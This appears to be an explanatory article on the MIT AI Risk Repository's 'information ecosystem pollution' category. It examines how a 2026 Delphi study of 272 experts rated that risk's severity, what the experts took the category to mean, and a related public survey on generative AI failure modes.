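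Peter Slattery described the repository as a database "that anyone can copy and use" in a TechCrunch report that MIT News summarised. Almost two years later, the repository's own team made detailed use of subdomain 3.2.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. This helps to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding.

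Two of the five researchers who ran the study, Alexander Saeri and Slattery, had helped to build the taxonomy. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though about four in five were from Europe or North America. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

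The team asked experts how serious each of the repository's 24 risks is, not whether the categories are well drawn. Before rating a risk, experts read its standard definition, which for 3.2 is the single sentence about personalised misinformation and filter bubbles. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For 3.2 that was 112 people, the seventh-highest number for any risk. This is surprising, because only twelve of the 74 source documents cover the subject. Perhaps much of the expertise lies outside general frameworks. The experts also assessed their own expertise, so some may have felt qualified to judge this risk because they follow the news.

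### How the severity scale works

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic, cost-effective efforts.

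MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the team turned these points into a single score. It numbers the levels from 1 to 5, multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results:

expected severity = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

An expert who gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent therefore has an expected severity of 2.55. Very different forecasts can have the same score. Someone certain of substantial harm gets 3, and so does someone who gives negligible and catastrophic harm 50 percent each. The levels also aren't evenly spaced. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than a million.

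The scale covers ten areas of harm, including financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Under "toxic or malicious content", the catastrophic level includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust", with civil wars and an inability to discern facts as examples. A complete loss of consensus reality would therefore count as catastrophic on this scale, even if nobody died.

Partial loss is harder to rate. "Widespread misinformation campaigns" are a minor harm in the column on democratic norms, but "nationwide disinformation" is an example of severe harm in the column on content. In the instructions published with the ratings, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level when several types of harm are possible, which would point to "severe". Not every expert seems to have done this. One who rated disinformation (4.1) used the democratic norms column because it seemed the most relevant,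 and another, who rated 3.2, reasoned from economic and physical damage.

### Where 3.2 came out

Subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information, was one of the five most severe risks under business as usual. Its mean severity was 3.44, and experts gave it a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophic harm (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 18.1). Subdomain 3.2 was not in the top five, so its mean was no higher than 3.44. The other limits in this table are likewise inferred from the study's rankings and thresholds.

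| | 3.1 False information | 3.2 Information ecosystem | 4.1 Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts claiming expertise | 71 | 112 | 96 |
| Mean severity, business as usual | 3.44 | At most 3.44 | At most 3.44 |
| Mean severity, with mitigations | 2.91 to 3.08 | At most 3.08 | At most 3.08 |
| Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | 5 to 10% | 5 to 10% | 5 to 10% |
| Experts naming it a top-three concern | At most 21.6% | 21.6% | 22.1% |

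The top five risks all had means between 3.44 and 3.49, so a risk ranked just outside them could have scored only slightly lower. How the forecasts were spread across levels of harm is more informative than the ranking. Experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe, although its mean of 3.49 was barely higher than that of false information. They evidently expected false information to do serious harm fairly reliably and extreme harm less often.

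The order changed when the team asked all participants, whatever their expertise, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Subdomain 3.2 tied for fourth place with dangerous capabilities, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), power centralisation (23.5 percent) and disinformation (subdomain 4.1). False information was not in the top five. If the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have received 12.5 percent. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 213 responses, which would mean that 46 people chose 3.2 and 47 chose 4.1.

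*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers two general explanations for such differences. Risks outside a person's field may seem more salient, or experts may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture. The scale includes a total breakdown of truth but barely covers a slow decline in trust. The team also acknowledges that its thresholds may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change, which could have lowered the severity ratings for 3.2.

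The categories also overlap, which further complicates the comparison. Someone worried about misinformation in general could use two or three of their choices on 3.1, 3.2 and 4.1, while someone else with the same worry might pick only one of these.

All of these figures are judgements, not measured frequencies. The team warns that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. It also warns that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

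### What the experts took the category to mean

The study's supplement contains five comments on 3.2. One commenter described AI flooding the world with low-quality or fake information, and feared that citizens would no longer agree on facts, that fake news could crash markets, and that false health information could cause panic. Another comment is about China, Russia and the United States using AI-generated media to spread distrust.

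A participant who named 3.2 as a top concern also described deliberate deception, writing that AI-enabled misinformation "is being weaponized in elections, public health campaigns, and social discourse". The repository, however, puts deliberate campaigns under 4.1.

The comment on state propaganda also describes a different problem, the loss of agreed facts. Without consensus reality, its author argued, "you can't have functioning markets, democracies, or international law". On this view, it hardly matters whether falsehoods come from a government, an error-prone chatbot or a spam site, because a society that cannot agree on facts can no longer coordinate, even to prevent a catastrophe.

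Another participant was mainly worried about identity. Websites often can't tell an AI agent from the person whose device it runs on, and the participant reported that companies have been unable to verify who their employees are, and governments who their citizens are. A public consultation means little if one actor can pose as thousands of people. This concern goes well beyond the one-sentence definition, which is about what people read and believe.

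None of the five comments mentions filter bubbles, even though they are central to the definition the experts read. The closest is a remark that companies deploying AI control "ranking" and "targeting". The team selected the comments partly for variety, so they can't show how common each reading was. But the team also wanted comments that reflected patterns across several experts, so it would probably have included one about filter bubbles if many experts had written about them.

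The mean severity for 3.2 therefore probably combines estimates of several harms. One expert may have been rating large amounts of bad text and another the effects of foreign propaganda. The experts could have noticed this when they saw each other's comments between rounds, but the published comments still differ widely.

Subdomain 3.1 has a similar problem. Its definition covers information that AI systems spread "inadvertently", but one expert justified a high rating by citing the cost of scams, and another wrote about falsehoods that keep fascist governments in power. The repository has separate categories for fraud and propaganda, so some of the severity that experts attributed to 3.1 may belong there. This makes its lead over 3.2 harder to interpret.

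The study is inconsistent about how distinct the categories are meant to be. Its design notes call the taxonomy "mutually exclusive" and say that experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks, but a footnote in the main text says that the repository's coders did not treat the categories that way, which matches the repository paper. The team lists overlap as a limitation, noting that disinformation and declining trust in institutions are linked but that the taxonomy "forced distinct labels".

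People who see only the study's results get yet another impression of the category, because the charts and the website summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, shorten its name to "Loss of consensus reality". This drops "pollution", the word that best fits the flood of poor content that one of the experts described.

### How much of the harm comes from AI?

The expert who wrote about propaganda thought that 3.2 might need a level above "catastrophic". The expert cited trade wars, a war in Ukraine that has "probably cost a trillion", and potentially millions of deaths from differences of opinion during the COVID-19 pandemic. These harms come from human disagreement in general, and people disagreed and went to war long before chatbots existed. To estimate the harm from AI, one would need to know how much worse AI makes those disagreements.

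A participant who was rating a different risk, unequal performance across groups, asked in a comment whether experts should estimate the total harm or compare it with a world without AI. In the survey question that MIT FutureTech published, experts rate how likely harm is "to occur from" each risk, which suggests a causal estimate but doesn't specify a comparison. The choice matters a great deal for 3.2 because political polarisation has many causes besides AI.

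One expert on false information doubted that AI would add much harm. The expert argued that people already have limited sources, know little, and believe misinformation from mainstream outlets such as television news, so the extra harm "has a ceiling". This is a reasonable point about how many false beliefs a person holds, but it is weaker as an objection to 3.2, because personalised systems could divide viewers of the same misleading broadcast without making any of them more misinformed.

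The ratings don't show whether AI systems divide people in this way, because the team asked how much harm would follow from each risk and did not test whether personalisation creates filter bubbles.

### Who should deal with it?

For nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For 3.2, some experts put more weight on deployers, the organisations that build AI systems into products or use them in their own work.

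One expert rated deployers "primarily responsible" after reading the other experts' comments. Deployers choose the distribution channels, default settings and targeting, and they profit when people stay engaged. Another expert thought the panel had overestimated what developers of general-purpose AI can technically do about the problem, and wanted deployers, specialised developers, users and communities to do more, partly through education. This expert added that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop and deploy AI, which may explain the confusion. As deployers, they could, for example, limit access for vulnerable people.

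How convincing this is depends on the harm. A company that runs a personal assistant can change how it tailors news to each user, but it has much less control over false text that people generate with the assistant and post online.

### Pollution inside the model

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of pollution to describe training data rather than the information ecosystem. The paper cites the repository among earlier taxonomies but is organised around "failure modes", which are recurring ways in which an AI system, or the people who make or use it, can go wrong and put someone at risk. One of them, "Data quality issues", includes training data that is "polluted with poor quality information" because nobody has cleaned it well enough.

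In this sense, pollution enters the model, whereas under 3.2 it spreads from AI systems into the information people share. Each can worsen the other if developers train new models on web pages full of AI-generated errors. They call for different remedies because a developer can filter its own training data, but no single company can clean up everything a society reads.

Li and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States about scenarios involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for nut-free recipes. In another, a user writing trivia questions asks for African countries that begin with K. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios to illustrate twelve failure modes, based them on publicly reported incidents, and had eight experts in responsible AI check which failures each showed.

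Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of failures in how developers design and release a system, such as problematic data collection. Damage to a shared information ecosystem would also be hard to spot, because although a user can check a fact in a chatbot's answer, they can't tell from one conversation whether other people are getting a different account of the news.

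Li and colleagues left two failure modes out of their taxonomy, one because it overlapped with others and the other, the resources that AI consumes, because it doesn't usually show up in a single interaction. Information ecosystem pollution (3.2) doesn't usually show up in a single interaction either, so scenarios that each describe one interaction are a weak test of whether the public recognises it.

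The survey participants also assigned responsibility more broadly than the Delphi panel. Many wanted users and the public to help address the risks, along with government and industry, while the panel rated users and other affected people as moderately responsible at most. The survey participants may have a point about 3.2, because an information ecosystem includes the habits of people who forward or check articles.
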